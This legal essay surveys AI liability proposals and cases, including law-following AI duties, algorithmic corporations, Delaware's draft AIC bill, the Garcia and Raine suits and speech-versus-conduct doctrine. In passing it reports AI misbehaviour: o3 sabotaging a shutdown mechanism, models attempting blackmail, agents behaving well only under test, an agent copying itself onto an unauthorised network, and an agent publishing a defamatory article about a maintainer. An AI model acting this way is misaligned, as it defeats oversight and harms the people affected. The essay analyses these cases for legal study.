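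O'Keefe and colleagues don't think lawsuits are enough, because lawbreaking by a capable AI agent may be hard to detect, causation may be hard to prove, and the company responsible may have no money. They would require AI agents to pass a test of law-following before government agencies could use them for risky work. They are much less sure about private companies, and suggest that developers might at least have to publish which laws their agents follow and how reliably. Their less familiar ideas include letting people cancel bad contracts that a lawbreaking AI agent tricked them into, and designing chips not to run any AI agent that lacks a certificate.

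Even if humans bear all the consequences, the AI agent's own duty arguably fills the gap in the kettle case, because a duty not to spread damaging falsehoods would give the court a wrong to find. Developers also learn from the duty what to build. The law could impose the same requirement on developers directly, without treating the agent as a legal actor, but then the standard for an AI agent might be lower than the one for the employee it replaced.

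### Anthropomorphism and reliability

Critics object that software has no intentions and so can't really obey or violate a law. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that an intention may be little more than a plan or disposition to bring something about, which an AI agent can have without feeling anything. They add that the law doesn't need to settle the philosophical question, since it already attributes states of mind to corporations because doing so is useful. If an AI agent repeatedly urges a vulnerable person to transfer money to its principal, it is hard to describe what happened without saying that the agent was trying to get the money.

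This seems right for the duty to refuse. Whether an AI agent broke into the rival's email does not depend on whether it has an inner life. The charge of anthropomorphism is stronger when people talk of AI actors to excuse the humans involved, but the article explicitly denies that developers and users should escape responsibility.

Doubts about the technology are more serious. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods often fail in the most advanced models, so a developer can try to build a law-following AI and fail. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives several examples of models pursuing goals that nobody chose for them, including some that tried blackmail in simulations. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that in 79 of 100 initial runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. The model resisted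 less when the instruction was to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down.

That sensitivity makes a licensing test less reliable. An AI agent might follow the law in the test but break it when a situation is described differently, or it might recognise the test and behave well until it was over. A test could still catch the worst systems, and a government would hardly be safer using AI agents without testing them. But a certificate would be evidence of how an agent behaves under certain conditions, not a guarantee that it will refuse an illegal order.

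### Which AI did it

Even a well-drafted duty is useless if nobody can tell which AI system broke it. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. You let your AI assistant speed up your home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Your connection improves. Three months later, the FBI arrives because your house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, every company says its system behaved properly, and according to the logs, the decision came from a version of the assistant that nobody recognises.

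The article divides the problem of identity in two. *Thin identity* means knowing which human is behind an act, much as banks are required to know who their customers are. This is difficult partly because the people behind an AI agent may prefer to stay hidden. *Thick identity* means knowing which AI is which, and whether the one that acted in March still exists in June. The law needs thick identity if it is to deter AI agents themselves, as the article argues it should. The article compares this to punishing a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage, even if the law also punishes Wal-Mart.

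Punishment deters only if it falls on the right agent. The article imagines identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never stop Betty. If the twins share all their goals and don't mind who achieves them, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty carries on. The law would have to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

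It can be hard to tell whether AI systems are one agent or several. Copies of one model may share a goal or compete, depending on their instructions. Models from different companies may work together so closely that they amount to a single agent. A long-running agent may have its model, memory and instructions replaced one at a time, until nothing of the original is left. Engineers can see all the numbers inside a model, but they don't understand them well enough to work out its goals.

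### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs* proposes the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. Peter Salib, a law professor who helped invent the A-corp, also argues that AI output isn't protected speech. The two positions are compatible because an A-corp would be able to own property and make contracts for practical reasons, and its AI managers would get no rights of their own.

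An A-corp works through digital keys. The owner gives an AI manager a master key, which lets it do anything the company can legally do. The manager can issue more limited keys, called tokens, to other AI agents. If the kettle shop's A-corp gives a purchasing agent a token for orders of up to $2,000 and the agent tries to order $3,000 of kettles, the supplier's software checks the token against a public registry and rejects the order. This avoids later disputes about what authority the agent seemed to have. An order within the limit binds the company, which can't plead that a subordinate exceeded its authority.

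A-corps deal with thin identity fairly well, because every valid act carries a company's signature and the registry connects the company to its human owners. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, since some people, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, have no chance to check an AI's credentials, and others, such as money launderers, don't want to. They would eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps when doing anything significant in public, and would make businesses that fail to check share the liability.

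The argument for thick identity relies on economics. An AI agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gives its master key to an AI with different goals may lose the company's money and will have no legal remedy. It therefore has a reason to share control only with AI agents that share its goals, and to give the others small, temporary permissions. A-corps that get this wrong will run out of money and fail. Over time, the surviving companies should each behave like a single agent with consistent goals, so the AIs can be counted without looking inside a model. Such an agent will avoid breaking the law if lawsuits reduce its resources.

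The idea is ingenious, but it depends on AI managers responding sensibly to incentives, which can't be taken for granted. Claude lost money running Anthropic's office shop even though its task was to make a profit. Competition would eventually get rid of bad managers, but a company that fails because it ran out of money probably leaves unpaid debts, and some of its creditors will be the people it injured. A human owner could also take the company's money as dividends and close it, as Arbel and colleagues admit in a footnote. An AI manager that expects this has less reason to protect the company's funds.

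### Delaware's draft

The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft bill that would enact a cautious version of this idea. It would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, with one owner and an AI agent as its manager. The draft expressly makes the manager an agent of the company, which American common law doesn't allow a computer program to be. The version dated June 2, 2026 has no bill number and names no sponsors, so it was evidently not yet before the legislature. Because it imposes a tax and fees, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

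Delaware would admit these companies only to a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which a business can get exemptions from particular rules. The applicant must be a Delaware business. It must describe what it wants to test, the risks to customers and bystanders, and how it would wind the test down, and swear that it can switch the AI agent off. A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, normally has 30 days to decide, and the applicant can't appeal. The agency responsible for a rule can veto an exemption from it. Criminal law, consumer-protection law and liability for damages still apply.

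The owner must put enough cash into the company to meet a minimum that the Secretary of State will set. The company also needs enough capital for its line of business, and its assets must exceed its debts by at least the minimum. It can't pay money out to the owner if that would leave it short.

The AI manager must document every action in a signed record. The records include everything the AI agent received as input or produced as output, and the owner must keep them for at least two years after the trial. They are much more complete than the records most human managers leave, but the sandbox's regulators could not release the records they obtained to the public.

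Before dealing with anyone, the company must give the owner's name and registration number, explain that the owner has limited liability, and state when the trial will end. It must also say that Delaware doesn't endorse the project and where to complain. The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines to exclude individuals. Read literally, an AIC could therefore sell to a shop but not to an individual customer. The limit is sensible for an experiment, but it doesn't protect bystanders, who receive no disclosure because they never agreed to deal with the company.

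The Secretary of State could suspend a trial immediately and order the company dissolved if the Secretary had reasonable grounds to believe that the company was breaking the law, harming residents or going beyond its approved purpose. Each trial would have to finish within 24 months, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

The company's short life makes the experiment safer but also makes it a poor test of the A-corp theory. In that theory, an AI manager behaves well because its company has a future to lose. A manager whose company will close on a known date has less and less to lose as the date approaches. Delaware's draft doesn't depend on the theory being true, however, because the company keeps the same name and registration number even if the owner replaces the AI agent. The draft mainly addresses thin identity and does not address thick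 identity.

### States that ban AI personhood

Other states appear to have moved in the opposite direction. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah passed a similar law in 2024 that also covers plants, bodies of water and the weather. These lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about legal rights for parts of nature, such as rivers, as about rights for AI.

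The bans on AI personhood probably wouldn't stop either proposal. A legal actor has duties but no rights, so it isn't a legal person as O'Keefe and colleagues use the term. In an AIC or an A-corp, the legal person is the company, and states already recognise companies. American states also generally recognise companies from other states, so a Utah court might have to deal with a Delaware AIC despite Utah's ban. A judge there could decide that the company amounted to AI personhood, but its ownership by a human or an ordinary business would be a good argument against that.

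The bans do prevent a defendant from arguing that its chatbot is a separate person who should take the blame, as Air Canada seemed to argue in *Moffatt*, though courts would almost certainly reject that argument anyway. The European Parliament considered something closer to real personhood in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to look at making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. By 2020 the Parliament had concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

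Much of the disagreement about AI personhood arises because people mean different things by the word. People who think of personhood as recognition of moral worth find AI personhood absurd or alarming. Arbel and colleagues think of it as a label that identifies who can be sued and what property a court can take, and they note that many lawyers were scandalised when corporations got the same label. In their view, the case for AI personhood depends on whether it helps people whom AI agents harm.

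### Does the company shield its owner?

The main objection to an AI company is that it might let owners keep the profits of an AI agent and leave other people with the losses. The law professor Lynn LoPucki would ban algorithms from running businesses because he expects such companies to be useful mostly for crime.

Suppose the kettle shop sets up an AIC to do its buying and gives it $20,000. The AI manager sends the false email about the rival's kettles, and the rival wins $300,000 in damages. If a human employee had sent the email, the shop would owe the full amount. Under the Delaware House of Representatives draft, the shop is not liable under agency law for what the AIC does if the AIC had adequate capital at the time. The rival might collect only $20,000 of the $300,000.

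Defenders reply that the capital rules prevent this. The rules do help, particularly since American law generally lets people form an ordinary limited liability company with almost no money. The rival could argue that $20,000 was never "sufficient capital" for a company that sends unsupervised emails about its competitors. If a court agreed, the shop would lose its protection. But "sufficient capital" is vague, and a regulator who sets the minimum in advance will find it hard to guess how much damage an AI agent might do.

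Another part of the draft may help the rival more than its drafters intended. The owner must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor can enforce that obligation. A $300,000 judgment would leave the company with far more debts than assets. Read literally, the draft would then require the shop, as owner, to put in more money, and the rival could enforce that requirement. That would largely cancel the limit on the owner's liability, so a court might well read the obligation more narrowly. Before it passes the bill, the legislature should decide whether it wants to limit the owner's liability or make the owner keep the company fully funded.

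The draft also preserves some claims against the owner, however much capital the company has. The shop would be liable if it used the company for fraud, or if it let the company do business that the shop knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. The shop would also remain responsible for its own conduct. The rival could still try to prove that the shop was careless in choosing or setting up the AI agent, but would lose the right to be paid without proving that.

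The other reply is that signed records and a registration number would let the rival quickly trace the email to the company that sent it and to that company's owner. This improves on the story about the home network, in which nobody could identify the culprit. But the registered owner can be another Delaware limited liability company, and Delaware doesn't require those companies to name their owners in their formation papers. The sandbox application requires more information, but the public has no right to see it. Arbel and colleagues propose a stricter version than Delaware's, which would require companies to disclose their owners and have courts be quick to hold those owners personally liable when they abuse the company form. Even so, disclosing who owns a company doesn't ensure that the company has any money.

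Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly by arguing that making a human pay deters nothing if the human couldn't have prevented the harm. This overlooks the owner's ability to decide whether to let the AI agent act at all. A shop may be unable to predict what its agent will write to suppliers, but it can always choose not to let the agent write to them, and it will think harder about that choice if it is liable for all the harm. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

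Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on what the AI company (AIC) replaces. The rival is better off with an AIC than with an anonymous swarm of AI agents or an empty shell company run by an AI agent, but worse off than with a shop that uses an AI agent under its own name and answers for it as it would for an employee. Delaware's draft allows an AIC to buy liability insurance but doesn't require it. Compulsory insurance, like the insurance most drivers must carry, would help the rival more than a signed record of the email.

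## AI as a product for which its maker answers

A rival kettle maker who can collect only $20,000 from an AI company might prefer to sue the business that built the company's software. Under the product view, such a suit is normal. Some supporters of this view also think companies use the other two framings to avoid paying.

### Speech when regulated, machine when sued

Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, accuse AI companies of calling a chatbot's output protected speech when a state tries to regulate the chatbot, but blaming the machine or the user when the output hurts someone. In Colorado, for example, xAI described every choice in building Grok as expressive. Yet after Grok praised Hitler in the summer of 2025, xAI blamed a software update that it described as separate from the model, and an apology went out in Grok's name. For two decades, Google told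 American judges that its search results were its own opinion, but it then answered Wolf River's libel suit by saying that its AI Overview only summarised the web.

Some of the examples are weaker than others. In a case about a teenager's suicide, OpenAI claimed free-speech protection and also said it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. Those positions are compatible, because a publisher can claim free-speech protection for a text without promising that it is accurate. American procedure also lets defendants plead alternative defences that contradict each other. But xAI's and Google's accounts of who is responsible for the words their AI produces are hard to reconcile, and a legislature could reasonably make them choose.

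Stanger and Schneier want Congress to enact three rules. Companies that build or deploy an automated system would be liable for its outputs unless a human adopts them, as the tenant did when she signed the chatbot's letter to the council. Social-media companies would be responsible for feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement, because the law would treat the ranking as the companies' own conduct and not as editorial judgment. Machine-generated political messages would have to carry a disclosure.

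Of the three, the liability rule matters most for people injured by AI systems, and read literally it goes further than product liability. If a chatbot correctly explained to a man how to prune a tree and he then fell off his ladder, the developer would be liable even though nothing was wrong with the output. Stanger and Schneier surely don't intend that, but they need a way to distinguish injuries caused by faulty outputs from other accidents, as product law does with the idea of a defect.

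### What an injured person has to prove

American product liability law developed around physical goods. Somebody who buys a kettle can't inspect its wiring, but the manufacturer can test the kettle, improve it and insure against the injuries it causes. So courts hold the manufacturer strictly liable for a defect.

The injured person still has to prove several things, including that the item is a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, but it also includes things such as electricity when people buy and use them in much the same way as tangible property. Software is more likely to qualify under the second part of the definition.

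The product must also have a defect. If one kettle in a batch leaves the factory with a loose wire, it has a *manufacturing defect*. Language models seldom have this problem, because every customer gets an identical copy. A *design defect* affects every kettle of that type, even those made correctly. Some courts ask whether the kettle was as safe as an ordinary buyer would expect. Others weigh its risks against its usefulness, usually by comparing it with a safer design that the manufacturer could have used.

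Suppose the lid comes off when the kettle tips over, scalding one buyer in 100,000 at an average cost of $300,000 per injury. The injuries then cost $3 per kettle sold. If a $1 catch would keep the lid on, the design is defective without it. If the only effective catch costs $10, the kettle may pass the test, although the manufacturer should still warn buyers about the lid.

A chatbot's equivalent of a metal safety catch might be a filter that detects talk of suicide, stops the conversation and shows a crisis line number. The filter would cost very little to run, but it would also cut off novelists, nurses and some unhappy people who wanted to keep talking. A jury would find it much harder to put a price on those losses than on the metal catch. Nina Brown, whose work on chatbot libel Jotwell reviewed, suggests other design defects, such as favouring sensational material over accurate material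 or neglecting steps that make invented claims less likely.

Even a well-designed product can be defective if it comes without a proper warning. The manufacturer must warn about dangers it knows or should know about. A claim for failure to warn fails if the buyer didn't read the warning she got or already knew about the danger, since a better warning would have changed nothing.

The defect must then have caused the injury, and the injury must be of a kind the manufacturer could foresee. This is often the hardest step when someone dies by suicide or attacks other people after using a chatbot, because a person's own decision comes between the product and the injury.

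Finally, the injured person usually has to show physical harm. Under the *economic loss rule*, a buyer who has lost only money generally has to rely on the contract with the seller. The shop whose assistant overpaid a refund by $270 would therefore have a weak product claim, and so would most businesses whose AI agents make expensive mistakes.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with characters, some of which imitate fictional people, celebrities or therapists. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) tells his story as his mother, Megan Garcia, alleged it, because at that stage of the case a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true.

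Sewell spoke mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He spent more time alone in his room, quit the school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away until the end of the school year. Five days later he found the phone and told the character he was coming home to it. The character encouraged him, and he died by suicide moments later.

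Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked at Google on an earlier chatbot, which Google declined to release. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that the app was a service, not a product.

Judge Anne Conway accepted part of the free-speech argument in May 2025. She held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma had barred from buying the seller's beer. But the company had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway said it had not explained how the two were similar in the relevant way. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, so the company could raise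 the argument again with more evidence.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticizes the judge's analysis as cursory. The criticism is partly fair, because she faulted the company's comparisons without offering much of a test for when generated text would count as speech.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product, but only as far as Garcia's claims concerned its design. Courts generally don't treat ideas, images or words as products, and she didn't either. Garcia's complaints about the design were that the app failed to check users' ages, had no way to report problems, didn't let users exclude indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a driver had hit someone while using Lyft's app. The trial judge in that case had treated the app as a product because the alleged defect was in the app and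 not in any idea it expressed.

The division is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to human mannerisms. The characters typed "Uhm" and "Heh", and many insisted that they were real people. These are both design choices and words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A future defendant will probably answer that every conversation depends on some design.

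She let most of the other claims proceed. By releasing the app, the company had created a foreseeable risk that it could control, so it owed users a duty of care. Garcia's claim about warnings survived because she alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. She didn't have to show that she usually read warnings. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

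In January 2026, before any jury heard the case, Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. They didn't disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the lawsuit.

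The best-known American ruling that a chatbot app can be a product came from one trial judge, who ruled on untested allegations, and no appeals court reviewed it. It has still had more practical influence than that suggests, as more families have sued. Eric Goldman expected this in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, where he warned that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope or might allow their lawyers to overrun the AI industry.

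### The mushroom book

In 1988, two people picked and ate wild mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* identified as safe. They became so ill that they needed liver transplants. When they sued the publisher, the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). The court explained that a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets consists of paper and print, which may be a product, and ideas, which are not. A reader injured by a defect in the physical book can therefore bring a product claim, but a reader harmed by acting on its contents can't.

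Judges have applied the same reasoning to other media. In a claim much like Garcia's, Sheila Watters blamed her son's suicide on *Dungeons & Dragons*, which she said had absorbed him until he couldn't separate the game from reality. She lost because the alleged harm came from the game's storylines.

Tyler Tone of FIRE uses these cases in MTSU's explainer to argue against product liability for chatbots. He reasons that readers can weigh an idea and reject it, while a driver can do nothing about an accelerator that sticks. He adds that a carmaker can test an accelerator, but nobody can predict everything people will do with words. He shares the worry behind *Smith v. California* and expects that developers facing liability would stop chatbots from discussing useful subjects such as cleaning chemicals and leaking roofs.

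Tone also describes a case that directly conflicts with Conway's approach. A family sued Netflix over a girl's suicide after the release of *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager who kills herself. Like Garcia, the family tried to avoid the free-speech precedents by attacking the product's design, an algorithm they said targeted vulnerable children. The court rejected the argument because, it said, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

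One reply comes from *Winter* itself, where the judges distinguished the mushroom guide from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. The judges suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. An app that people buy to identify mushrooms from photographs looks more like a chart than like the guide, but a general chatbot that someone asks about mushrooms is harder to classify.

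Tone's argument about prediction is also weaker for chatbots than for books. An author never learns which of her readers is in danger, but a chatbot company has the whole conversation on its servers, and its software can react while there is still time. A lonely 14-year-old is less able to reject an idea than Tone's ordinary reader, particularly when the idea comes from a character he believes loves him.

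Courts can probably best preserve *Winter* without exempting every chatbot company by looking at what the plaintiff says the company should have changed. A company can add an age check, a parental alert or a limit on session length without any judge deciding which ideas are acceptable, so a claim that it should have done so can proceed as a product claim. A claim that the chatbot should have expressed a different view of death is much closer to the case against *Dungeons & Dragons*. Netflix would have had a harder time under this approach, since it could have changed its algorithm without changing the series.

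None of this helps a company whose AI agent breaks into someone's computer. MTSU's explainer accepts that such tangible harms may not involve speech at all, and that existing tort law was made for them.

### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that the company's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. If a jury believes this, their claim about ChatGPT's design will be much easier to prove, because OpenAI already had software that detected the danger and only needed to make it end the conversations or alert someone.

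In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI invoked the First Amendment and its "as is" terms, and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT by getting round its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Misuse is an established defence in product law, but a manufacturer has to guard against misuse that it can foresee, and OpenAI could foresee that some teenagers would try to get round a safeguard. A jury might still find that OpenAI had done enough, or that Adam would have died anyway.

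The court in *Raine* does not seem to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT was defective. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many similar cases against OpenAI in California are now part of one coordinated proceeding.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Attorney General's office's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its ten counts include negligence, public nuisance, design defect and failure to warn. It cites as examples Adam Raine's death and a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University whose alleged gunman used ChatGPT.

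Florida applies several tests in its design-defect count. Its best point is that ordinary consumers don't expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. Its weighing of risks against benefits is odder, because it cites OpenAI's own warnings to include the possible extinction of humanity among ChatGPT's dangers. That danger may be serious, but it hasn't injured anyone in Florida. As an alternative design, the state proposes a chatbot "without the harm-causing features", which is more a goal than a design. Elsewhere it objects more specifically to the lack of adequate age checks.

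Florida's consumer-protection statute applies whether or not ChatGPT counts as a product, because it covers any good or service, "whether tangible or intangible". The state mainly has to prove that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it wasn't. The statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

The lawsuit moved to federal court in the summer, and Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, describes its return in September. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that on September 28 Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside guardrails. There is no sign of a decision on that request. Such an order would go well beyond the normal remedy in product law, which is to make a manufacturer pay for an injury after it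 happens.

On October 14, eight more states brought similar cases. Bernard and Hendrix report that the cases focus on OpenAI's safety claims and on children, but also cover the danger of AI agents committing computer crimes. Iowa's case includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

Private lawsuits over the Florida State shooting may produce the first ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of them, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in one of the cases OpenAI also argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. This argument seems more promising, but whether it works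 will depend on what the gunman told ChatGPT.

### Services and the new European rules

Most people never own a copy of the AI model they use; it runs on the company's computers, and they pay a subscription or use it for free. American judges disagree about whether online platforms that work this way are products. In 2023, a California state judge thought Facebook was more like a service because it connects people, while a federal judge in the same state held that particular features of social-media platforms were enough like physical goods to support a product liability claim.

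Calling ChatGPT a service rather than a product affects how much an injured person has to prove more than it affects whether she can sue. She could still sue OpenAI for negligence, as clients sue dentists and accountants, but she would have to prove that the company was careless, which is difficult when the evidence is inside its training process.

The European Union has dealt with this problem by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 to replace rules from 1985, lists software as a product. The recitals include AI systems in that category, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical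 complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that seems likely. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage, which matters for people harmed by conversations with chatbots.

However, the recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. The Court of Justice of the European Union drew the same line under the old rules in a 2021 case similar to *Winter*. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. European judges will therefore have the same trouble as Conway in separating a chatbot's design from what it tells people.

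The directive also excludes purely financial losses and damage to reputation. It would not have helped the Munich publishers who were accused of a scam in Google's AI Overview, or a shop whose AI agent overpays for kettles.

### A product that many people modify

Unlike a kettle, which leaves the factory finished and has one purpose, a language model has thousands of uses, and the businesses that buy access to it write their own instructions and connect their own tools. When the shop's assistant overpaid the refund, the model got a number wrong, as all models sometimes do, but the developer can plausibly argue that the shop built the dangerous part.

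Under American law, the manufacturer of an electric motor is generally liable only if the motor itself is defective or if the manufacturer helped design the finished machine, since it may not know whether a customer will put the motor into a fan or a saw. A developer that sells general access to its model is in much the same position, but one that helps a hospital build a system for prescribing drugs is more like a manufacturer that helped design the machine. Conway took a similar approach in *Garcia*, where she let a claim against Google for aiding and abetting proceed partly because Google had allegedly adapted its computing services to Character Technologies' needs instead of providing the same services it offered everyone.

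Courts would still have to decide what counts as a defect in a system that nobody expects to be right every time. They could compare error rates. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 answers, and an extra check would reduce that to once in 100,000 but block one harmless question in 500. A jury can weigh those figures much as it weighs the cost of a safety catch against the scalds it would prevent. The plaintiff would need the developer's test results and an expert to explain them, so the European disclosure rules may prove more useful than the definition of a product.

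Under the European directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product after its sale and outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. A developer that keeps control of its software remains liable for defects its own updates introduce. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies must settle among themselves how to divide the cost.

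California has adopted a narrow version of what Stanger and Schneier want. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make companies liable for everything their AI produces. The injured person still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ordinary claim.

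The statute also preserves the defences that companies rely on. A defendant can still dispute causation, blame another person or company, and argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. When an AI agent causes the harm, the foreseeability defence is very close to the argument that California has banned. If an agent broke into a stranger's network, its developer could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but could still argue that nobody could have predicted the break-in.

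## Where speech ends and conduct begins

Free-speech arguments can protect the email in which a shop's AI assistant explains a mistaken refund, but they do little to protect the refund itself. Much of what AI agents do falls between the two. To decide where speech ends, a court could ask whether the output informs a reader or operates a machine, whether the words are part of a crime, or whether a human contributed anything expressive. An article that an AI agent published in February 2026 is a good test of all these approaches, because it looked like ordinary speech but apparently nobody had asked for it.

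### The article about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. As Willison (2026) recounts in *12th February 2026*, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The account belonged to an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work on a computer unattended.

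Shambaugh rejected the change. His *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, and that he had set this task aside for beginners. Writing up the task had taken him longer than making the change himself would have.

The agent then searched through Shambaugh's past contributions and wrote a roughly 1,100-word article accusing him of prejudice, hypocrisy and selfishness. It published the article on its blog and posted a link under the rejected code. Activity records that Shambaugh collected show this happened eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity by the agent. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent later posted an apology but left the article up.

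About a week after the article appeared, the agent's deployer came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The deployer had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the deployer usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the deployer denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. Read literally, one sentence in the deployer's statement means that the deployer did tell the agent what to say, but it is probably missing a "not".

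OpenClaw agents work from a file that describes their personality. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech. The agent could edit the file, and the deployer didn't know when those instructions had first appeared.

No outsider has seen the agent's full logs or learned the deployer's name. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the deployer directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the article or prompted it by hand in a chat window. His evidence includes details as small as the apostrophes, which are straight in the article but curly in the deployer's statement, suggesting that someone typed the statement in a word processor.

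*No One to Blame* (2026), a study of accountability for AI, emphasises that the agent had a human-looking identity on GitHub, a blog and X. That emphasis seems overstated, since Shambaugh had recognised it as an AI agent before the article appeared. But he couldn't tell from that who had set it running.

### A reader or a machine

In *Machine Speech* (2013), the law professor Tim Wu asks when the First Amendment protects an algorithm's output. Computers constantly exchange information to fly planes and navigate traffic. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute quotes Wu's worry that they make "trillions of invisible decisions each day", any of which might count as protected speech. Wu answers that courts already exclude some communication from protection because of its function. A telephone company carries other people's messages and a satnav gives a driver directions, so neither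 is a speaker in the constitutional sense.

Healy (2020), in *Functional Speech*, imagines a laboratory that treats Huntington's disease by sending a molecular message into a patient's cells. When the Food and Drug Administration objects, the lab replies that its message is a true statement about where a gene lies, and that the agency can't stop it from sharing knowledge. Healy calls this functional speech, meaning speech designed to convey information to a machine or other object with no human in between. A tool call fits that definition. If the lab were right, almost any technology could be the subject of a free-speech claim, because so much technology works by passing information.

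Judges faced a version of this problem long before AI agents, because programmers read code and machines run it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not the information it conveyed. A recipe produces nothing until someone reads it, decides to cook and does so, while code can make a computer act almost at once. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

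In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a company sold software that generated signals to buy and sell currency futures, and it urged customers to follow them without second-guessing. The court found that the signals, used in that way, did not deserve the protection given to speech. It didn't matter that a person had to act on each signal, because customers were supposed to do so mechanically.

*Vartuli* should worry any business that hopes to turn an AI agent's actions back into speech by having an employee approve them. If the employee approves every suggested refund without reading it, showing her the suggestions first does little to make them speech.

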